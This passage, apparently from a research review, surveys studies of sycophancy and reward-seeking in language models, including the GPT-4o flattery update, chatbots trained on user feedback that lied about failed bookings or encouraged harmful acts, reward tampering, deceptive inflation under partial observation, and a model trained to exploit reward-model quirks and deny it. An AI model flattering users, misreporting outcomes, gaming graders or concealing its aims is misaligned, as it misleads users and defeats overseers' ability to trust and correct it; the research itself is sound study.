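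| What the user does | What the assistants tended to do |
|---|---|
| Asks for comments on a text and mentions liking or disliking it | Gave warmer comments if the user liked it and harsher ones if not |
| Questions a correct answer | Apologised, and sometimes switched to a wrong answer |
| Hesitantly suggests a wrong answer | Answered correctly less often |
| Credits a famous poem to the wrong poet | Discussed the poem under the wrong name without correcting the user |

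The first test used mathematical solutions, arguments and poems, and the effect was similar whether the user claimed to like the text or to have written it. In the second, the user challenged the answer only by saying "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest producer of rice in 2020, then apologised and changed its answer to India. Assistants gave in even when they had rated their answers as highly certain.

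The third test used the hesitant wording that Shapira and colleagues later borrowed. It cut accuracy by up to 27%, affecting Llama 2 the most and GPT-4 the least. For the fourth, Sharma and colleagues used only poems that the assistant could attribute correctly when asked directly. An assistant that could name John Donne as the author of "Song" would still discuss it as Sylvia Plath's.

The second and third tests are open to some doubt, because a user who objects may know something, and a sensible assistant would take that into account. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this and call the right amount of deference a nuanced question. The assistant's error with the poems is harder to excuse, because it had the correct fact and nothing in the user's request required leaving it out. Wei and colleagues, however, had seen little sycophancy from ChatGPT and Google's Bard in preliminary trials of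 their own questions, so the amount a researcher finds depends a good deal on the test.

### What the ratings rewarded

Since all five assistants had learned from human feedback, Sharma and colleagues examined that feedback. They took 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset and had GPT-4 describe how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. They then fitted a statistical model to predict from those features which answer the person chose. It was right 71.3% of the time on comparisons it hadn't seen, about as accurate as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

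Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer was chosen, though not always the best. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. The largest effects of any single feature raised an answer's chances only from 50% to about 56%.

Training can enlarge this small advantage. A 56% chance of winning corresponds to a gap of about 0.24 between two answers' scores. If agreeable answers had that advantage and nothing else differed, training that pushed toward higher scores with a strength of 4 would raise them from 20% of replies to about 40%.

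In this dataset, the crowd-workers who chatted with the models also picked the replies they preferred, so the user and the evaluator were the same person. An answer that agreed with the user therefore agreed with the person whose choices determined the reward, and the ratings could not teach a model to tell the two roles apart.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) reexamined the same dataset and two others with a better measure. Because agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophantic, they used a language model to judge both whether each user's claim deserved agreement and how far each answer agreed with it. In the Anthropic data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, and the rest were ties. In a dataset that sampled evaluators across five countries to capture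 diverse values, the two figures were almost equal.

Evaluators' preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. In the Anthropic data, they preferred the more agreeable answer by 14.5 points for correct factual claims, but by only 3.4 points for mistaken claims about morals or relationships. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers, the preference for agreeing with mistaken claims on these topics was 23.4 points, so some groups of evaluators reward bad agreement heavily.

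Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that it is too strong to say that people generally like flattery and models learn to supply it. They suggest that if most users in a dataset are right, evaluators will have good reason to reward agreement, and the model may learn to agree with users whether or not they are right. As in Cotra's thneeb problem, two rules fit nearly all the examples. A model could become sycophantic this way even if its evaluators never made a mistake.

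### Convincing answers to hard questions

Sharma and colleagues tested well-written wrong answers using 266 misconceptions, some from a podcast that debunks nutrition and wellness fads. In each prompt, a user states a misconception and asks for a comment. The team had a model make 4,096 attempts at a persuasive answer agreeing with the user, and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They then compared these answers with two kinds of truthful answer.

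The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive falsehood higher than a bare correction 95% of the time, partly because the falsehood was a full, polished reply and the correction was curt. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually scored it higher than the falsehood, but for the hardest misconceptions the falsehood still scored higher 45% of the time.

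Crowd-workers also did the second comparison, without internet access. They didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, so flattery influenced them less and they mainly had to judge which argument was better. They preferred the truthful answer overall but became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. More ratings from similar people would therefore not remove the problem.

Sharma and colleagues also optimised against the Claude 2 reward model in two ways. When they sampled up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude and kept the highest-scoring one, the chosen answers were less likely to follow users' wrong answers or repeat their misattributions of poems. During the reinforcement learning of Claude 2, however, biased feedback and the repetition of users' mistakes both increased. Some sycophancy was already there when that stage began, so earlier training must have contributed. They argued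 that reinforcement learning would have removed the sycophancy if the reward model had strongly penalised it.

The reward model picked more truthful answers when the researchers put a request for truthfulness at the start of the conversation it was scoring. So it could distinguish truthful answers from sycophantic ones better than its ordinary scores suggested. On the hardest misconceptions, the researchers drew 4,096 answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic, and the Claude 2 reward model picked a sycophantic one about 75% of the time. A perfect judge of truth would have done so about 25% of the time, because for some misconceptions hardly any of the answers were truthful.

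### An evaluator who sees only the log

The crowd-workers could read both answers in full and lacked only the knowledge to judge them. Often evaluators also see only part of what happened, which Casper and colleagues listed as a separate problem and classed as tractable. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what training on human feedback does in such cases.

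In their model, the system sees everything that happens and the evaluator sees only some of it. The evaluator forms a belief about the rest and rates accordingly. Standard training doesn't know this, so it takes the apparent value of an outcome for the true one. Over many attempts, the two are related by simple arithmetic:

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

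Lang and colleagues prove that if the behaviour that looks best to the evaluator isn't truly the best, the evaluator must overestimate it by more than the best behaviour, underestimate it by less, or both. They call the first case deceptive inflation, because the system looks better than it is, and the second overjustification, because the system gives up some real value to make a good impression.

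Both can arise in the same small example. An AI system has installed one piece of software and can now try to install a second, which the user wants. A success is worth 5 and a visible failure is worth -1. The evaluator sees only a log, which records failures but not successes. The system can turn on detailed logging, which also records successes, but the clutter annoys the user and reduces the value of a success by 1.

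If the installation works 80% of the time, trying quietly is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 1 = 3.8, trying with detailed logging is worth 3.0, and doing nothing is worth 0. But doing nothing and succeeding quietly both leave a silent log, so the evaluator has to guess which happened.

| What the system does | True value | Apparent value if the evaluator thinks a silent log means success 70% of the time | Apparent value if the evaluator thinks so 40% of the time |
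|---|---|---|---|
| Tries quietly | 3.8 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Tries with detailed logging | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 3.5 | 2.0 |

With the trusting evaluator, training favours doing nothing, which is deceptive inflation. With the suspicious evaluator, it favours the cluttered log, and the user loses 0.8 of value because the log includes proof of success that they would rather not read. With these numbers, the switch happens at 60% trust. The user wants the quiet attempt, but it never looks best at any level of trust, because doing nothing produces the same silent log without the risk of a visible failure.

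Overjustification was a new idea in a debate that had mostly been about deception. It may describe the copied summaries of 2019, which were easy to check. It also suggests that making evaluators more suspicious only changes which mistake training produces.

Lang and colleagues define deception in terms of false beliefs and the score that produces them, without reference to intent. By that definition, the 2017 robot hand was deceptive.

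One remedy is to give the training procedure information about what the evaluator sees and believes, so that it can infer what they want. In the installation example this recovers the right behaviour, and small errors about the evaluator's beliefs do little harm. In another example the system can run a command that hides error messages. A successful run produces the same log whether or not the system used that command, so the evaluator's comparisons can't be used to learn how much they mind it, however many are collected, and training may still favour hiding errors. Casper and colleagues' label of "tractable" therefore holds for only some cases where the evaluator sees only part of what the system does.

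Casper and colleagues mention sycophancy in their survey under evaluators' harmful biases, which they class as a tractable problem, and again under people's capacity to be misled, which they class as fundamental. This is defensible. Developers can choose evaluators with fewer prejudices, and the survey notes that OpenAI had picked its evaluators partly for agreement with its researchers, but no developer can hire people who are impossible to fool. For the fundamental problems, Casper and colleagues recommend either avoiding human-feedback training or adding other safeguards to it.

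### Answers that persuade, manipulate and tamper

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary human-feedback training makes wrong answers more convincing, using tasks with known answers. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote computer programs. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each argument, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more when they judged correctly. After training, evaluators approved the arguments 6 to 9 percentage points more often and the programs 14 points more often, but the models' accuracy hardly improved. On questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, approval of the wrong answer rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the reading task and from 30% to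 48% in programming. In the reading task, the trained model invented more believable evidence and stopped contradicting itself. In the programming task, the trained model's programs were harder to read, so the students relied on a few simple tests, which the faulty programs passed. This last result is partly due to the design, since the researchers had rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests in order to imitate how students check code.

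Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users instead of judgments from paid evaluators. Another language model simulated the users, and the researchers chose situations where they expected trouble. A travel-booking chatbot learned to claim that a failed booking had gone through, because users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it. In therapy-like conversations, a chatbot learned to encourage drug use or violence when the user wanted encouragement. When the researchers made only 2% of the therapy users easy to win over in this way and had the rest reward good advice, the chatbot learned to give harmful answers to the 2% and sound advice to everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language were no worse than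 before training. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI blamed thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback for a flattering update to ChatGPT in 2025.

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues asked whether a model that learns to flatter will go on to tamper with its own reward. According to Wen and colleagues, Denison's team gave a model hidden space in which to reason and trained it on deliberately flawed rewards that led it towards known misbehaviour such as flattery. Williams and colleagues report that the more serious tampering appeared only in very rare cases and after a carefully built sequence of training tasks. So flattery can lead to tampering, but the experiment offers little guide to how often that would happen by accident. Wen and colleagues make a similar objection to the method, that people had designed the rewards to be exploited.

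### Strategy or selection

Cotra had predicted much of this in outline. Evaluators reward some falsehoods, and assistants tell users things that the same assistants reject when asked neutrally. The chatbot with 2% vulnerable users even seems to adapt its behavior to the kind of user it detects. Someone who already found her argument persuasive could reasonably take these findings as early confirmation.

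But ordinary selection explains most of the same results with fewer assumptions. Models agree with users even after training that involved no human ratings. The assistants in Sharma and colleagues' tests also flattered users who had no control over any reward, as they would if flattery were a habit carried over from training. A model that agreed only to be rewarded would have no reason to continue after training, unless it couldn't tell that training had ended.

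The chatbot's behaviour toward the vulnerable 2% of users is less unusual than it looks. It received a description of each user, and the descriptions of vulnerable users hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Harmful answers got a thumbs-up when those hints were present and a thumbs-down otherwise. Reinforcement can tie a behaviour to a cue like this without any reasoning by the model about why the cue matters.

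Williams and colleagues also let the trained chatbot write out its reasoning, which they hadn't done during training. It mostly justified its harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes while planning to deceive the user for their own benefit, and rarely stated an openly harmful aim. They call this motivated reasoning. It reads more like an excuse for behaviour the chatbot had already learned than a plan to earn approval. The researchers drew no firm conclusion, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its answer.

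Wen and colleagues' models may not have known that their answers were wrong. They were fairly small, and when the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, the models got more answers right and misled people far less. The team also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code on a cue, but it did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' model. Either the model contained no sign of deliberate deception, or the detector could detect only the kind it had been tested on before.

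Most of these experiments changed the user's opinion but not the grader, so a model could do well with a simple rule such as "agree with whatever the user says". To separate the two readings, a researcher would need something like the county archivist in the bridge example. The researcher could, for instance, tell a model that its grader marks down agreement and see whether it stops agreeing.

Filtering out bad examples can have the effect Cotra feared from correcting them, a model that misleads people less visibly. Williams and colleagues had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often reduced the harm. In the booking task, though, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk users out of travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. The second model had removed the lies but not the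 discouragement, which training then rewarded.

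## Sycophancy in chatbots used by the public, 2025–2026

Williams and colleagues trained their chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In April 2025 OpenAI added the same kind of ratings from real users to the training of ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The company began withdrawing the updated model four days after releasing it.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Bloomberg reported a case, repeated in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, in which someone posing as a person with an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness, and it wrote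 them.

OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals at once, covering whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects which replies become more common. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback and of ChatGPT's memory, and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

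OpenAI didn't publish the weights, but an example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the old reward scores a frank reply 1 point above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the gap 0.4 points towards flattery. The frank reply leads by 0.6 after any one change, but the flattering reply leads by 0.2 after all three. If the model starts out flattering people 20% of the time, and training pushes with the strength of 4 used for the bridge question, flattery ends up in 0.5% of replies under the old reward, 2% after one change and 36% after all three. A team that tested the changes one at a time would have seen only a small rise in flattery.

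OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, had given a simpler explanation, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later OpenAI listed user feedback as one of several causes and said that it had "likely" amplified the shift. Outsiders would need the training data to check either account. The case is therefore good evidence that OpenAI thought users' ratings had made its model more sycophantic, but weaker evidence of how much of the change those ratings caused.

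### What the tests showed before release

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests, checks for dangerous uses and has in-house experts talk to the model. It then runs an A/B test, giving the model to a small number of users and comparing the results with those of the existing version. The April update generally did well in the automated tests, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and were researching related problems such as emotional reliance.

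Some of the experts said the model felt slightly off. They were more concerned about a change in its tone and style, and nobody flagged sycophancy by name. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results than to these impressions and released the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies, and how people used the model. The ratings had just become an extra training signal, so a model that had learned to get more approval would also do better on the test. Ziegler and colleagues had warned in 2019 about testing a model on the people who trained it.

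OpenAI watched early use over the weekend and by Sunday saw that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, to let personality problems block a release even when A/B tests look good, and to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

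### When the user is the evaluator

Unlike the contractors who were fooled by the robot hand in 2017, a ChatGPT user who presses thumbs-up may have asked about their own marriage, health or job, and has to live with the result. Users also press the button straight away. If ChatGPT encourages someone to send an angry letter to their sister, and the sister stops speaking to them a week later, the thumbs-up stays in the data.

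Researchers also cannot instruct and check millions of users the way Stiennon and colleagues instructed and checked their contractors, and users choose which replies to rate.

A chatbot has fooled a user who would have rated its advice lower had they known the outcome. A user who wants comfort, knows they are getting it and rates it highly for that reason has not been fooled. Both users give the same rating, so training can't distinguish the two cases from that alone.

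### How agreeable the models are

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues at Stanford University measured how widespread the problem was in 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers. They counted how often a model explicitly approved of what the user had done or planned to do. On 3,027 requests for everyday advice, the models approved 48% more than people, who did so 39% of the time. The team also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the forum had decided that they were. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

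The third set contained 6,560 statements about harmful, deceitful or illegal actions, and the models approved in 47% of the replies that gave a clear verdict. The typical model gave a clear verdict on only 1,432 of the statements, so it explicitly approved of roughly one harmful action in ten. Replies that helped with the plan without giving a verdict don't count as approval, though a user could reasonably take them that way.

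In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half, which tested longer conversations. A version of Claude played the users in about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns, and a Claude model scored the results. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o, and two of its own.

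Every model except OpenAI's o3 struggled with sycophancy to some degree. The most worrying conversations involved simulated users who seemed to have delusions. Models typically questioned the belief at first and suggested getting help, but when the user ignored this, they became encouraging after a few turns. This happened with all six models and was especially common with GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Given instructions that emphasised empathy, even o3 advised a simulated cancer patient on how to gather evidence that their oncologist was poisoning them. It never expressed doubt as the story grew to include several murders and organised crime.

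These results show why a single-question test can miss the problem, since a model's first answer may be sensible. They don't show how often real users encounter the problem. Bowman and colleagues say the absolute scores mean little because they depend on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 test scenarios. They add that the models ran without the instructions and filters built into ChatGPT. Anthropic reported moderate progress on sycophancy in its next model, Claude Opus 4.1.

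A later OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, still gave way under pressure. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested it under four conditions. In one, they told it to put accuracy first and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. In two others, they told it to be mildly or strongly agreeable, and in the fourth they added no instructions. They then asked it questions about common misconceptions and had a simulated user repeatedly challenge its answers. They also gave it each side's account of the same quarrel.

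| Instructions | Correct after repeated challenges | Accepted the user's framing without question | Told both sides of a quarrel that they weren't at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 81.9% | 20% | 19% |
| None added | 59.6% | 50% | 25% |
| Be mildly agreeable | 44.7% | 59% | 41% |
| Be strongly agreeable | 8.7% | 72% | 63% |

The four versions did equally well on a general knowledge test without pressure, at 53–54%, but differed in how easily a user could talk them out of a correct answer. A few sentences of instruction removed more than half of the errors the ordinary version made under pressure, so at least part of this sycophancy is easy to reduce.

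### What agreement does to people's judgement

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends.

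Those who got the supportive reply felt more in the right, by 2.0 and 1.5 points in the imagined disputes and 1.0 in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or change, by 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 points respectively. When participants wrote a letter to the other person, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read support. Telling people the reply came from an AI system lowered their opinion of the reply but didn't reduce its effect on them.

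The size of these effects depends on the comparison. According to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title, the researchers instructed one chatbot in the live chat to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified. The experiment therefore measures the difference between the two chatbots' effects, and some of that difference may come from the critical one. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but found that people often took them as approval. Without a group that talked to nobody, the experiments can't show whether a sycophantic chatbot leaves people worse off than thinking on their own would.

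Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), two economists at Carnegie Mellon University, did include such a group in the experiment they report in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, and the result surprised most of their colleagues. They gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as investing money, forecasting the stock market or sharing a sum with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, some after talking to an ordinary chatbot, and some after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic. If sycophancy pushes people further in the direction they already favour, the two sides on each question should end up further apart.

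The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. But the two camps ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without a chatbot, and people became more accurate on tasks with a right answer. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82% had predicted the opposite. The extra-sycophantic chatbot pulled the camps together less than the ordinary one, and its effect was statistically indistinguishable from no chat.

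Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the useful information in a reply outweighs its flattery. That is plausible for a stock forecast, where the user is missing facts, but less clear for a quarrel with a friend, where the user mostly needs to see the other side. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person. In both studies, more sycophancy did more harm or less good. They differ on whether an ordinary chatbot does net harm, and only Conlon and Schwardmann had the group needed to measure that.

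Studies of beliefs give mixed results too. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people on political topics and warned of AI "echo chambers". But as Conlon and Schwardmann read the results, standard chatbots had no effect on attitudes, and only chatbots told to agree or disagree sometimes shifted them. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, used a version of a 1960 puzzle in which people try to discover a hidden rule. An unmodified chatbot hindered them and inflated their confidence about as much as a deliberately sycophantic one. A chatbot can do this without saying anything false, by offering examples that fit the rule the person already has in mind.

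Most of these studies involve one conversation. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day. The chatbot was either sycophantic, neutral (giving several perspectives) or challenging. By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social contacts than people with the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale), although they spent as much time with others. This difference is small, and the researchers had registered the measure as exploratory, so the finding needs to be replicated.

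### How much agreement people reward

If people always rated the more agreeable reply higher, training on their ratings would push models towards ever more agreement. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that people do tend to prefer such replies. Participants rated the supportive replies 9–15% higher in quality than the critical ones, trusted the supportive chatbot more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They called it objective and fair about as often as others called the critical one that, so many evidently didn't notice the flattery.

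But the preference for agreeable chatbots seems to level off. In Naveed and Fain's study, 200 people discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of the four versions of the chatbot. They rated the version that put accuracy first lower than the ordinary one (for satisfaction, 3.76 against 4.41 out of 5), even though it was instructed to be respectful. They rated the two deliberately agreeable versions no higher than the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

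A simple explanation for all three results is that approval rises with agreement up to a point and then falls, and that ordinary chatbots are already near that point. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest something similar. They also sent standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time. If this explanation is right, training on users' ratings increases sycophancy only until people like the chatbot best, which may not be where it helps them most. Naveed and Fain can't say how much of the effect came from disagreement and how much from a colder tone. They also measured accuracy and satisfaction on different tasks, so their study has no cases of people choosing a wrong answer over a right one.

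The April update seems at first to fit this picture badly, because users in the A/B test liked a version that the public soon rejected. This may be because exaggerated compliments please the people who receive them but look absurd to others who see them in screenshots. People may also enjoy such compliments at first but find them irritating after repeated use.

OpenAI's promise to weigh long-term satisfaction would help with the second problem but not with the effect Ibrahim and colleagues reported, because their participants remained satisfied with the sycophantic chatbot for all three weeks and felt better understood by it over time. Any loss was in their relationships with other people, which ratings of the chatbot don't measure. OpenAI also planned to let users choose among several personalities. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try the sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots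 without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them.

### Lawsuits and official warnings

In August 2025 the parents of a California teenager who had killed himself sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged him and deepened his isolation. More families sued that November, and OpenAI denied responsibility. Cheng and colleagues include the first case among those they cite as linking sycophantic AI to self-harm and suicide. Allegations in a lawsuit aren't proof, though, and experiments that measure average effects can't establish what caused one person's death.

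In December 2025 dozens of US state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs, and asked for safeguards, including independent audits. Cheng and colleagues also want regulators to require tests of a model's behaviour before release. They doubt that the market will solve the problem, because users reward sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann are less worried, because their participants didn't want more sycophancy than they already had.

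The researchers' vocabulary reached lawyers along with their findings. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the April update defines a sycophantic model as one that single-mindedly pursues human approval, which is Cotra's extreme sense of the word. OpenAI's explanation of the update does not depend on the model being that single-minded.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying customers within days because so many people complained. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, and some users protested again. By then GPT-4o was at the centre of the lawsuits but also had some of the most devoted users of any chatbot, so their approval would have been a poor guide to whether OpenAI should keep it.

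### Two earlier predictions

Christiano predicted in 2014 that people would quickly notice an approval-directed agent's mistakes. In one sense the April update supports his prediction, because OpenAI recognised the fault within three days and undid it within five. It could do so because the change was sudden and many people were comparing the new version with one they remembered.

The milder sycophancy of ordinary chatbots gave users no such contrast. Researchers had measured it since 2022, and it was still there in the 2026 tests. Users who can't tell a flattering adviser from an objective one won't report the flattery. In April 2025, expert testers raised concerns and people quickly complained, but the signals used in training and testing looked good, including the ratings that were supposed to carry people's judgement into the model.

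Cotra forecast in 2022 that simple fixes would remove most everyday harms. The fixes work when companies apply them. OpenAI reduced the damage in one evening with a new system prompt, and Naveed and Fain's instructions made a chatbot much harder to talk out of a correct answer. But the harms persisted, which counts against the forecast as a prediction of what companies would do.

She had counted on commercial pressure and on people recognising the harms. These work against prejudiced speech, which users complain about, but not well against flattery, which users often enjoy and don't notice. So it's fairer to say that she misclassified sycophancy than that her fixes failed. Sycophancy arises because evaluators reward it, as they do the dishonesty that she expected the fixes to leave in place.

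### Is this only a product problem?

A sceptic can accept all of this and still think that it is weak evidence about advanced AI. On this view, the April update was an ordinary product mistake. OpenAI tuned its product to please customers, as social media companies had done, but measured the wrong thing and went too far. It fixed the mistake by restoring the old version. GPT-4o didn't resist this or hide anything, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model had worked out how its ratings were produced. Ordinary consumer protection might deal with any remaining problems.

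The sceptic has described the mechanism correctly but underrated it. GPT-4o drifted towards what its evaluators wrongly rewarded, and checks that relied on the same kind of evaluator missed the drift. This happened at a company that knew about sycophancy, discouraged it in its written rules and employed people to look for odd behaviour. The problem was caught because anyone could read a ChatGPT reply and see that it was fawning. People won't have that advantage with a long piece of research or a large program that they can't follow.

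This reply supports the concern about capable systems whose work people can't judge, and I think the sceptic should concede that. It doesn't support the claim that such a system would knowingly exploit its evaluators. The user studies varied the chatbot's manner and measured how people responded, so they didn't test whether the chatbot was exploiting anyone knowingly.

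## Tests for reward-seeking in frontier models, 2025–2026

To test whether a model knowingly exploits its evaluator, researchers have to change what the model believes about the evaluator. By 2025, the way developers trained their strongest models had made such a test more urgent.

Those models increasingly work as agents, carrying out long tasks step by step with tools such as a file editor. Developers train them heavily with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, most often coding tasks where the reward depends on whether the code passes a set of tests. Fatigue and flattery don't affect this kind of grader, but it checks only what its designers thought to check, and a coding agent can often see or guess what that is. Working out what the grader rewards is therefore a useful strategy on almost any task.

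Researchers call a model reward-seeking when its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader or evaluator rewards. Reward hacking is different because it doesn't require the model to represent a grader at all. A model can learn to skip difficult tests as a habit, much as the robot hand of 2017 learned to hover in front of the camera. A reward-seeker also need not cheat, because it will do good work wherever the grader rewards good work. Reward-seeking is therefore hard to detect, since a well-behaved reward-seeker produces the same output as a model that aims only to do the task.

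### A model built to please its reward model

In 2025 Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately built a reward-seeking model so that teams of investigators could practise uncovering its aim. That December, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the exercise on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and described both versions in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025).

Researchers first trained a model on documents describing about 50 supposed quirks of the reward models used in human-feedback training. According to the documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, answers that end with film recommendations and numbers with needless decimal places. The researchers then trained the model to prefer answers that exploited these quirks, but left five quirks out of that training. Afterwards the model exploited those five more often as well. It knew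 about them only from the documents, so it had learned something closer to a general aim of getting high scores from reward models than a list of habits.

One of the supposed quirks was a strong dislike of answers admitting that flaws in training had affected the model, and the researchers used it to teach the model concealment. Before this stage, when a user asked about its odd way of giving probabilities, the model gave a full explanation of biased reward models. Afterwards it said the format was "simply a way of expressing probabilities that I find helpful". An automated interrogator that had easily extracted confessions now got almost none, even when the researchers told it which quirks to ask about.

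Sheshadri and colleagues also found a feature inside the model that became active when the model exploited a quirk, whether the quirk concerned films or decimal places. The same feature responded to the documents about reward models, but also to chemistry and other technical writing, so it is at best a rough sign of the hidden aim.

The experiment shows that a current language model can act on beliefs about its reward in ways nobody demonstrated to it, and can then deny doing so. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces such a model, because the researchers had to teach it the facts, the habit and the denial.

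### Planting a belief

In July 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published the first attempt to measure how far a company's own training had produced reward-seeking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) reasoned that a reward-seeker's behaviour should change when its beliefs about the grader change.

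Simply stating the grader's preferences in the prompt is not a good way to change a model's beliefs about them, because models suspect a trick. In one of the researchers' trials, a model that read about a grader's preference took it for a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership. Another model chose what users wanted because it expected graders to reward this, so its choice was reward-seeking even though both models looked well behaved.

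Højmark and colleagues instead put the belief into the model by training it further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, textbooks, meeting transcripts and style guides, written as though a certain fact were true. A style guide, for example, might mention that OpenAI's automated graders give higher scores to a certain way of writing code. The documents described only what somebody rewards or prefers, never an AI system acting on that information, because the model might have imitated it.

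The results of planting a single belief in a model were hard to interpret. A model that adopts a style after learning that the grader likes it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like the style too. The researchers saw this kind of inference in a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading that European law required a certain style, the model concluded that the leadership must support the law and adopted the style.

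So they made two copies of the same model and set the grader against someone else in both. The first copy reads that the grader rewards a feature f, while another authority D, such as users, prefers the opposite. The second copy reads the reverse. If R is how often the feature then appears in the model's work, the grader gap is

R(grader wants f, D wants not-f) − R(grader wants not-f, D wants f)

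For most of the study f was a matter of taste in the programming language Python, such as whether to build a list with a one-line expression, called a comprehension, or with a loop. Three invented models show how the measure works:

| Invented model | Comprehensions when the grader wants them and users want loops | Comprehensions when the grader wants loops and users want them | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
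| Follows the grader | 100% | 0% | +100 points |
| Follows users | 0% | 100% | −100 points |
| Keeps to its own habit | 70% | 70% | 0 |

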